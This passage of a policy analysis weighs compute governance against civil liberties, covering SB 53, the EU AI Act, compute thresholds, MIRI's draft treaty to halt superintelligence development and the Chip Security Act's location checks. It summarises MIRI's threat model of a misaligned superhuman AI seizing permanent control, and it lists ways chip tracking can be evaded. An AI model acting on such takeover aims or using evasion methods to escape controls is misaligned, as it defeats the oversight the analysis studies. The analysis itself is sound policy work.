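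Under SB 53, California officials can at most read what companies submit and ask a court for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Neither the framework nor the reports include a list of customers, and the law doesn't require anyone to add anything to chips. A company might monitor its users more closely to spot incidents in time, and an incident report could describe what one user did. The risk that the law could expose private conversations is therefore real but fairly narrow, and AI companies already look for misuse without being required to.

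Europe gives its regulator more power. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These powers could badly hurt a business, and a hostile Commission might abuse them, but they apply to a model's provider and not to the people who use it. Other parts of the AI Act limit surveillance directly. They ban the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and restrict live facial recognition by police in public places, though with exceptions. But the Act will also require some high-risk systems, which it defines by their use instead of their compute, to keep automatic logs that may record information about individuals.

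An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, was closer to what critics fear. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, keep records of their internet addresses, and be able to shut down their computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It had needed only his signature to become law in the state where much of the industry is based, so the critics were not imagining such measures. But the legislature later passed SB 53, a safety law with none of these provisions, which counts against the claim that safety regulation must lead to surveillance.

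Readers can apply the same test to Illinois's SB 315, or to the next state's bill, by checking whether its threshold is low enough to cover ordinary firms, whether it requires handing over customers' names, and whether it places any requirements on hardware.

It also matters who can change a threshold later. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act, although Ansari notes that the law sets no formula for this. In California, a state department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must vote on. A critic who worries that the law's scope will gradually expand should prefer California's arrangement, while someone who thinks AI moves too fast for legislatures will prefer the European one.

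### The researchers' own warnings

Some of the clearest warnings about compute governance come from the people who developed the idea. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) repeat their earlier warning with Sastry about authoritarian regimes and add that "some things are better ungoverned". They expect that companies would try to capture the regulator and that controlling large amounts of compute would give officials new opportunities for corruption.

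The longer paper they drew on goes into more detail. Sastry and his co-authors observe that almost everything people do now involves a computer, so monitoring computation could reveal their health, politics or friendships. A central register of who is computing what would attract spies and thieves. They cite Thierer and Howard on the danger of centralised control and agree that it is serious.

They propose five limits:

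- Regulators should leave out small-scale computing and chips that are not meant for AI. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.
- Where a rule does touch sensitive information, officials should collect as little as possible and use technology that hides the rest.
- Governments should restrict compute in advance only when the possible harm is too large for anybody to compensate afterwards. Fines and lawsuits should deal with everything else.
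- Regulators should review their thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, and loosen them as well as tighten them.
- The law should limit what regulators can ask for and from whom, and provide for judicial review, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and public reports.

These recommendations are sensible, and the first provides most of the protection, because a rule that never applies to laptops cannot be used to search them. The fifth matters most if the first fails, because courts and inspectors are the remaining safeguard when somebody proposes a wider scope. But the list is only advice, and the Commerce Department's cloud proposal, published a few weeks earlier, covered foreign customers of any size.

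The same researchers also describe much stronger measures, including a government reserve of compute that could speed up or slow down AI progress, and a "start switch" for risky training runs that several parties would have to approve. They present these as options to study, and Sastry and colleagues say they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable, so it seems unfair to treat the options as a plan. But some of the best-known advocates of limited oversight have not ruled out going further, and readers who want only limited oversight have good reason to ask for the limits to be written into the statute.

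### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

The case for limited oversight assumes that a large training run is a reasonable sign of a dangerous model. Hooker (2024) disputes this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. When she wrote, no model in use met the American threshold, although existing models were already doing harm.

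Her best evidence is that small models often beat big ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion adjustable weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many. Better data and training methods made up for the smaller size. But these comparisons are based on the number of weights, while the laws count operations. A small model that trains on far more text can use as much compute as a large one that trains briefly, so the examples are stronger evidence that size is a bad guide than that compute is.

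Hooker also thinks the laws leave room for cheating, because they don't specify how to count operations. She would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to each year's models, and combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. She led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer that made a similar case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere has a commercial interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make her wrong about the science.

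Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply to her directly. They accept that compute is a crude proxy, and say that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Regulators should then base the precautions they require on the results of that examination, such as tests of what the model can do. Compute suits the initial screening because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an outsider can check it. It also rises with cost, so a compute threshold automatically spares small firms.

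This answers much of Hooker's complaint, since a filter can be useful even if it flags some harmless models and misses a few dangerous ones. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute. Heim and Koessler would reasonably reply that, with the same methods, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually ends up with a weaker model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

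But the compute threshold may be a less precise filter than its defenders suggest. By Heim and Koessler's own figures, refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more compute would. They would leave this work out of the compute count because it is hard to measure and happens repeatedly. So a model below the threshold could easily be more capable than one above it. Distillation can also produce a model that is nearly as good as a large one but stays below the threshold. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that staying below it might not exempt a model in Europe, where the Commission can also classify models by benchmarks and other indicators.

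A fixed threshold will cover more developers as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. That would burden a small regulator and some of the companies, but it would still be far from surveillance of the public. The revenue thresholds in California and New York would also exempt smaller firms from the main duties, even if they trained a very large model.

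The effect on civil liberties depends largely on what would replace compute. An index like Hooker's might identify dangerous models more accurately, but officials would have to gather test results from many more developers, including small ones, to calculate it. Compute is a cruder measure partly because it requires so little knowledge of what anyone is doing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a harder problem. If a developer can make a modest model much more capable by giving it more computing power each time it answers, a threshold based on training will miss it. A threshold that caught it would depend on how people were using the model, so a regulator would need information about use that it hardly needs to enforce the present rules.

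## The case for a worldwide halt enforced through chips and research limits

Reporting rules can help a government learn that somebody is building a dangerous system, but they don't stop anyone from building it. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction therefore want a halt. The most far-reaching plan for a halt that has a full legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, sets out fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence everywhere. The articles include much, but not all, of what critics fear.

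### Why the authors want a halt

Developers do not write an AI model's goals into it, and nobody can reliably predict from a trained model's weights how it would behave in a new situation. Scher and his co-authors argue that a system much more capable than people, with the wrong goals, could take control permanently, so researchers would get no second attempt. They want to stop well short of such a system because nobody can say in advance how much training would produce one.

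They also think a halt has to reach every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

The authors think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the agreement, and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI eventually outperforms humans at every task. That is a lot of worried experts, but most respondents put the chance below 10 per cent. A smaller risk would still be alarming, but it would be harder to justify a treaty that permits air strikes.

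The halt could last for decades, according to MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement that accompanied the draft agreement. The agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests lifting the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling AI and broadly agree that their methods work, but it leaves the exact conditions open.

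They say the political will for this does not exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still say so in the abstract of the version they published in conference proceedings in July 2026. The draft is therefore good evidence of what some prominent safety advocates want, but not of what any government is about to do.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement and could act only when both agreed. Under it, a technical body would keep registers of chips, coordinate inspections and update the rules. Either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits, the size of a permitted chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

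Under the proposal, other countries could join, and nearly all are expected to, with sanctions available against reluctant ones. They would have little say, because the two council members could amend the agreement by themselves and everyone else could only recommend changes. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

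Critics would probably call this a world government, and they would be partly right. The coalition would have no parliament, army or general power to make laws, and the two rival governments would do much of the checking through their own intelligence services. An earlier version of the team's proposal relied on a much more centralised international authority. But on advanced AI, two governments would make binding rules for all the others. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, so both would end up with a German company's chip register and training plans.

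### The limits on training

The draft sorts new training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without telling anybody.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval beforehand and must accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

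A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. Many of those models took more than 10²⁴ operations to train and have public weights, but the authors think governments can still stop people from making large improvements to them.

These numbers are far below the thresholds in existing law. Training would become illegal at a tenth of the computation that brings extra duties in the European Union, and at a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 roughly 50 to 100 models had passed the proposed limit. People could keep using all of them, but companies could not train new ones at the same scale. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the figures are low because it is uncertain how much computation a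 dangerous system would need.

The approval process is intrusive. A developer would have to submit all its training code and give inspectors supervised access to all its training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it started. They could restrict the developer to an approved list of techniques, ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. A Brazilian university training a medium-sized language model might therefore need the consent of two foreign governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the data could include medical records, bank details and trade secrets. Their plan would require every access to be logged and forbid inspectors to take storage devices or data away. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but foreign officials could still read the material.

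### What sixteen chips can do

Training limits are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft therefore bans any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s outside registered, monitored facilities. Suppose that each H100 achieves half its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training:

- Sixteen chips together perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
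- They reach 10²² operations after 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.
- They reach 10²⁴ after 125 million seconds, or about four years.

The authors use 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed, and get 7.3 days and two years.

Someone with sixteen unregistered chips could break the approval rule for smaller runs within two weeks, perhaps without anyone noticing. Breaking the outright ban would take years of continuous computing, by which time the chips would be old and someone might have revealed the project. The chip limit therefore mostly enforces the ban, while the approval rule depends much more on people obeying the law.

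It protects the separate limit on existing models less well. By the same arithmetic, sixteen chips would reach 10²³ operations in under five months, or in about ten weeks at 8-bit precision. Someone could download a powerful open-weight model and illegally improve it on hardware that the coalition chose not to register.

Small clusters could also work together. Ten groups of sixteen chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about five months if distance did not slow them down. This would be illegal, because the draft counts machines working together on a job as one cluster wherever they are, but it might be hard to detect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) introduces a study of this problem. By May 2026 the definition of a cluster counted memory as well as speed, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, to make hidden training across several sites harder.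 The main thresholds did not change in 2026, and by late November MIRI had listed several follow-up studies but no new edition of the agreement.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much hardware, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The rule would cover cloud companies, every supercomputer, many AI start-ups and some academic departments. A firm with two standard servers of eight H100s each would be at the limit, and a third in the same building would put it over.

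Ordinary households would be far below the threshold of sixteen H100s. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so it would take roughly 50 to 160 home computers to match sixteen of them. But the definition includes graphics processors and treats machines in one place as a single cluster, so a visual-effects studio or a very large gaming café might exceed the threshold without ever having trained a model. MIRI leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex, which could exclude such businesses or include more of them.

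Owners would keep their chips after registering them. A big data centre could stay where it was, with inspectors and monitoring equipment. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to an approved building and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

### How governments would find the chips

An appendix describes how governments would locate existing chips, starting with the largest clusters. The times in the table below use the same assumptions as the calculation above, and the deadlines and methods come from Scher and colleagues.

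| Chips in the cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Target for finding clusters above this size | Most useful methods within a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | First day | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
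| 100 | 2.3 days | 8 months | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments for chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Two years | Compulsory reporting, payments for chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 8 months | 63 years | Never | None |

To catch large clusters, the proposal would even have inspectors visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a secret data centre. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so satellites and electricity meters are little help in finding a cluster that small. Investigators would need to rely on suppliers, technicians, informants and undercover officers. Finding smaller clusters would require more intrusion into people's dealings, which is a strong civil-liberties reason not to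 lower the limit.

Appendix D also casts doubt on the main text's timetable. Article V gives members 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the limit, but the appendix estimates that finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips will take two years. The authors also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If even a small share of those were in private hands, the hardest part of the search would be in a country where the police have few legal restraints.

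The authors admit that finding clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult, and say they chose a limit of sixteen partly because lower limits would be increasingly impractical. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post by other researchers announcing a review of eight proposals, considers treaties in general and suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police.

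Under the draft, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of anything bigger than one H100, in case buyers were assembling a large cluster, but the draft does not require a register of all such sales. It mentions updating chips' built-in software to report their location, but does not rely on this because owners could refuse the update and a capable state could probably defeat it.

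### Monitoring and switching off chips

Inspectors would monitor registered facilities continuously. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun a sample of declared jobs to see whether the operator had told the truth. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

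The draft also permits a kill switch, which would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify that their owners were following the rules. Current chips lack a secure way to do this, and the paper cites an estimate that good on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. Its notes on withdrawal describe a stronger version, in which the United States and China could permanently shut off each other's clusters, but the agreement does not include it.

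Chip factories would also come under supervision. The technical body would track AI chips from manufacture to installation, and the council could cap annual production. Countries outside the coalition would normally be unable to buy AI chips. Selling them any chip made with manufacturing technology from about the past fifteen years (28 nanometres or better) would require authorisation and tracking. This rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Coalition members could still trade such chips freely among themselves, but if a country refused to join, its citizens' supply of laptops might depend on a decision in Washington and Beijing.

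Existing chatbots could keep running. The authors want inspectors to see only what is necessary, and they focus on training because supervising how people use finished models would be more invasive. But they could leave use mostly unsupervised only because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Models have become much more capable since. The authors acknowledge that if the agreement were signed after AI systems could do that research, governments would have to check what people were asking the systems to do. Their reasoning implies that a halt would need more surveillance the longer governments wait.

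### Limits on research

The research rules go furthest beyond current AI law. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including methods for spreading training across many sites. It also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and into faster or more efficient designs. The reason is that better algorithms would let people do with a few chips what now takes thousands. Coalition members would supervise some of this research and forbid the rest.

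The draft would require members to stop people from helping with forbidden research in almost any way, and it specifically mentions teaching and publishing. The restrictions could also expand to new approaches to AI that use little hardware. But the draft explicitly permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities. This distinction is reasonable in principle but would often be difficult to apply, because a method for training a better medical model may well improve a chatbot too.

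The paper cites American nuclear law, which has treated some information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone writes it down, even a private citizen. It acknowledges that whether this violates freedom of speech remains unsettled. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled. The paper also cites the arms-export rules that the United States used until 1996 to hold back private work on encryption. That precedent is even less encouraging, given the earlier failure to restrict RSA. AI methods are more like encryption than like bomb designs, because thousands of people in private firms already know them.

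Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones, and the scientist's own government could sit in. Officials could also track where these scientists worked and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. The authors suggest that penalties may need to be severe, and in a footnote they raise the idea of making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

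How many people this would affect depends on how broadly "close to" a restricted topic is interpreted. MIRI's announcement puts the number with the relevant skills in the thousands or tens of thousands. In their notes on Article IX, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They also count about 70,000 people at the main AI conferences and around a million employees at the most relevant hardware companies. Monitoring only the technical staff at the top AI companies would be a serious intrusion on a small profession, but including all the hardware employees would mean surveillance of a large workforce. Scher and colleagues say governments could extend monitoring to chip engineers if they were willing to pay for it, although monitoring the engineers' companies would be cheaper.

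Informants would matter as much as interviews. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Employees of AI companies might welcome these protections even without a halt. The articles offer much less protection to people accused of forbidden research. A scientist could ask the technical body to clarify or change a rule, but the only formal dispute procedure is between governments, so someone whose career ended because of a mistaken classification would have to rely on national courts.

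### Enforcement between countries

If one country suspected another of cheating, it would be entitled to an explanation within five days of asking. It could also request a short-notice inspection. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than twenty such inspections a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could veto one of an American site. The formal inspections would therefore be weakest against the two countries most able to cheat. The authors sensibly expect both countries to rely on their own spies and satellites as well.

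Penalties would usually start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, any member could carry out cyber sabotage, seize chips or bomb a facility. These measures could also apply to countries that had never signed. The text rules out conquest and regime change, and requires the attacker to explain its actions publicly and stop once the danger is over. Other members would agree not to treat an attack that followed these rules as aggression.

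Two other provisions seem to weaken these safeguards. The definitions article would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government running a large but harmless project could be presumed guilty of the offence that justifies force. The council would review each attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, while smaller countries could not.

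### How much of the critics' description fits

This is a serious safety proposal, and critics are right that it includes a worldwide system for tracking AI chips. It would also give an international council authority over private data centres and research, allow remote shutdown, restrict what scientists may teach and publish, and monitor some of them individually. The paper acknowledges that parts of the plan could help an authoritarian government, but argues that an uncontrolled race would be worse.

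Other parts of the description do not fit. The draft does not provide for watching the general public, reading everyone's conversations with chatbots or putting monitors in home computers. People could run existing models on their own machines, train small ones without permission and own several of the chips the agreement mainly covers. Thiel also describes a single world ruler, whereas the council would consist of two hostile governments that can veto each other, which would make it harder for one of them to capture the system. If both governments wanted to keep power over everyone else, they might still find the system useful, and the rest of the world would have no vote to stop them.

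### A milder plan and a gradual one

Proposals for a worldwide cap predate MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combined a moratorium on dangerous AI development with principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A more recent alternative, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), was co-written by a member of the campaign group PauseAI. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop training above a chosen size. It mentions 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's figure, as a possible initial ceiling, and its list of mechanisms does not include a ban on research.

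In those respects their plan is milder, but it depends more on controls inside the chips. Hardware could enforce a limit on operations, require a renewable licence or shut down a large cluster automatically. A global register would track chips and their users, and sellers would verify the buyer's identity and the chip's later location. A scientist worried about academic freedom might prefer this plan, while a company worried about outsiders disabling its computers might prefer MIRI's. Because the plan leaves research alone, algorithms could keep improving, and the ceiling would have to be lowered repeatedly to keep the same protection. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect to revise it using expert panels and tests of what models can do.

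MIRI's team expects governments to adopt its agreement in stages. The plan in its appendix begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Both countries would start tracking chips at home. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate the ban only after that. The early stages look much like the limited oversight that more moderate advocates want, and a government could stop there.

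Some critics suspect that modest measures are meant to prepare the way for drastic ones, and these authors openly say that theirs are. To prepare for an international agreement, they want work to start now on locating the world's AI chips and developing hardware that would allow remote licensing and limits on use. They also ask the American government to set up a group to work quickly on location verification. A tracking system that export-control hawks built to keep chips from China would also make a halt easier to enforce.

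## The case for tracking exported chips

Unlike MIRI's treaty, the chip-tracking scheme closest to becoming law began as an effort to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the House bill as a response to reports that chips under American export controls were still reaching China.

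### Who wants tracking and why

The House sponsors include the leading Republican and the leading Democrat on the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. By March 2026 six Republicans and three Democrats were sponsoring Cotton's bill, according to the legislative database BillTrack50. Most supporters talk about rivalry with China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), a national-security lobby group, also compares the rivalry to an arms race in its endorsement. Dorsey (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that Americans can follow a pizza to their door but lose sight of their most important technology once it leaves the country.

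Chip smuggling is real, but nobody knows how much of it there is. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. One estimate is that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. Investigators have traced far less than that in detail. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the research group C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips on regional smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025. American prosecutors have also accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers, using false paperwork and dummy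 machines. The gap between the estimates and the traced shipments is a decent argument for better records, but it also means that nobody can say how much smuggling a tracking system would prevent.

Safety groups are part of the campaign. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, lobbies for the Act through its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But the Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues from Chinese military power, smuggling and America's lead in AI, rather than from the danger of losing control of AI. It also argues that smuggling can help a government watch its citizens, because China has used advanced chips in systems that track Uyghurs and other minorities. Critics of tracking seldom discuss this civil-liberties argument.

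Safety researchers have also made much of the technical case. IAPS estimated the costs, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, pointed out that Nvidia's processors already contain the encryption key needed for location checks. It is hard to tell how much the safety groups care about China and how much they are using the arguments most likely to persuade Congress. People who fear superintelligence have a further reason to support the Act, because halting its development would depend on similar tracking.

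At least one supporter clearly has that reason in mind. Rehman (2026) expects AI to become extremely powerful before some of the Act's deadlines pass, and complains about this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. But safety advocates do not seem to be the main force behind the bill. Wanting to weaken China's army is reason enough for lawmakers to vote for it, and fear of superintelligence is unlikely to explain a committee vote of 42 to 0.

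### How a server can tell roughly where a chip is

GPS is not much use for finding an AI chip. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Delay-based location verification relies instead on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It would work like this:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message containing a new random number.
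2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it. Another computer can't produce that signature without the key, and a recording of an earlier reply would contain the wrong number.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. It converts the time into a maximum distance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and this one has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most about 100 km.
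5. Other landmarks can repeat the test. The chip must be somewhere inside the area where all their circles overlap.

Suppose a company has bought chips for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of them after 10 milliseconds:

10 ms × 100 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of Singapore. Even Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip is not there or in mainland China. But it could be in Jakarta rather than Kuala Lumpur, because both are within 1,000 km. A radio signal travels faster than a signal in fibre, at nearly the full speed of light. Using radio would raise the limit to 150 km per millisecond, or 1,500 km in this example, which still rules out Hainan.

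A slow reply is much less informative. If the same chip took 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 3,000 km away by fibre, so it might be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Dorsey points out that a cheat can add delay but can't remove it, so tampering makes a chip's possible area larger. This helps security, because a smuggler can obscure a chip's location but can't easily fake one. However, honest customers with bad connections will sometimes look suspicious, and somebody will have to investigate them.

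The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. By the arithmetic above, doing that with a single fibre measurement would require a reply within about 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would have to be close to the data centre. IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, which is very little compared with the value of the chips. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers that Google already rents out, so the real cost might be lower. IAPS also thought the necessary update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million.

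The landmark's check would reveal which chip answered, when it answered and roughly where it was, but not what the chip was calculating, what data it held or who was using it. Repeated checks would also show when a chip moved or went silent. This is a small loss of privacy for a commercial data centre, whose address is rarely secret, but a foreign government that kept sensitive computers at an undisclosed site would mind much more.

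The method can fail in several ways. Someone who extracted the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen could put it in a computer in Singapore, which would then answer in the chip's place. An intruder who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. The simplest way to defeat the system is to disconnect the chip from the internet, since a smuggled chip can keep working offline without revealing its location. Investigators would still know which buyer last had the chip, and if checks were frequent, they would know within days instead of years. But many legitimate data centres also keep their machines offline for security, so a missing reply is only weak evidence of smuggling.

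Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that users could disable the checks or route them through proxy networks, other computers that relay traffic. He is right about disabling them. Relaying would fool a system that judged location by internet address, but it wouldn't help much against this one, because the relay would lengthen the signal's journey and the chip would still have to sign the reply. His better objection is that location often reveals little about who benefits. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and the landmark would get the same answer in both cases.

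### What the Chip Security Act requires

The bill has changed a lot since Cotton introduced it as the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The fullest later version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
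| First deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Basic requirement | Location verification on every covered chip before export | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion, which can be an inspection |
| Products covered | Chips and computers in listed export categories | Similar categories, but only products for data centres |
| Later mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
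| Kill switches | No mention | No instruction to require them |
| Physical changes to chips | No limit | No instruction to require them for location checks |
| Register of chips and users | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Waiver | None | Available under strict conditions |

Under the June text, the Commerce Department would first study the possible methods, their costs and their risks, and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. After that, an exporter could send a covered chip abroad only with an approved way of checking whether someone had illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". These are the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others the Commerce Secretary adds.

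Delay-based checks are one permitted method. Another is a periodic inspection or inventory at the customer's site. A company headquartered in the United States could instead certify that it had kept continuous control of its chips, which would suit an American cloud provider with data centres abroad. The department could also accept other methods and require different ones for different regions or companies. The Act would therefore not necessarily put a tracking function in any hardware. Rehman objects that it might do too little, because "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. An owner who knew when the inspectors were coming could borrow chips for the day, or show them dummy servers like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

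The duties would fall on companies that design or sell the chips, not on factories such as TSMC's that only make them. The final rule could also require companies to tell Commerce when a check failed or they saw signs of tampering, after allowing time for repairs. The text excludes any chip inside the United States. It also excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, so it would not affect people with powerful home computers in the United States or abroad.

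The clause on kill switches is weaker than supporters suggest. It says that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms, but the clause doesn't necessarily forbid the Secretary from requiring them. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law, and chipmakers could still add a kill switch by choice. A court might well read the clause as a limit on the new powers, since Congress evidently did not want the Act to lead to kill switches. People who want a ban would still be safer with the words "may not require".

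The original bill was much more open to such measures. It required Commerce to study workload monitoring and ways to modify illegally acquired chips, which could include slowing them down or switching them off remotely. If the department judged any of these methods appropriate, it had to require them within two years of finishing the study. It could add methods to achieve, among other purposes, "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary considered appropriate. That clause left the hardware's eventual uses open, so people who worried about function creep had good grounds for opposing the bill as Cotton wrote it.

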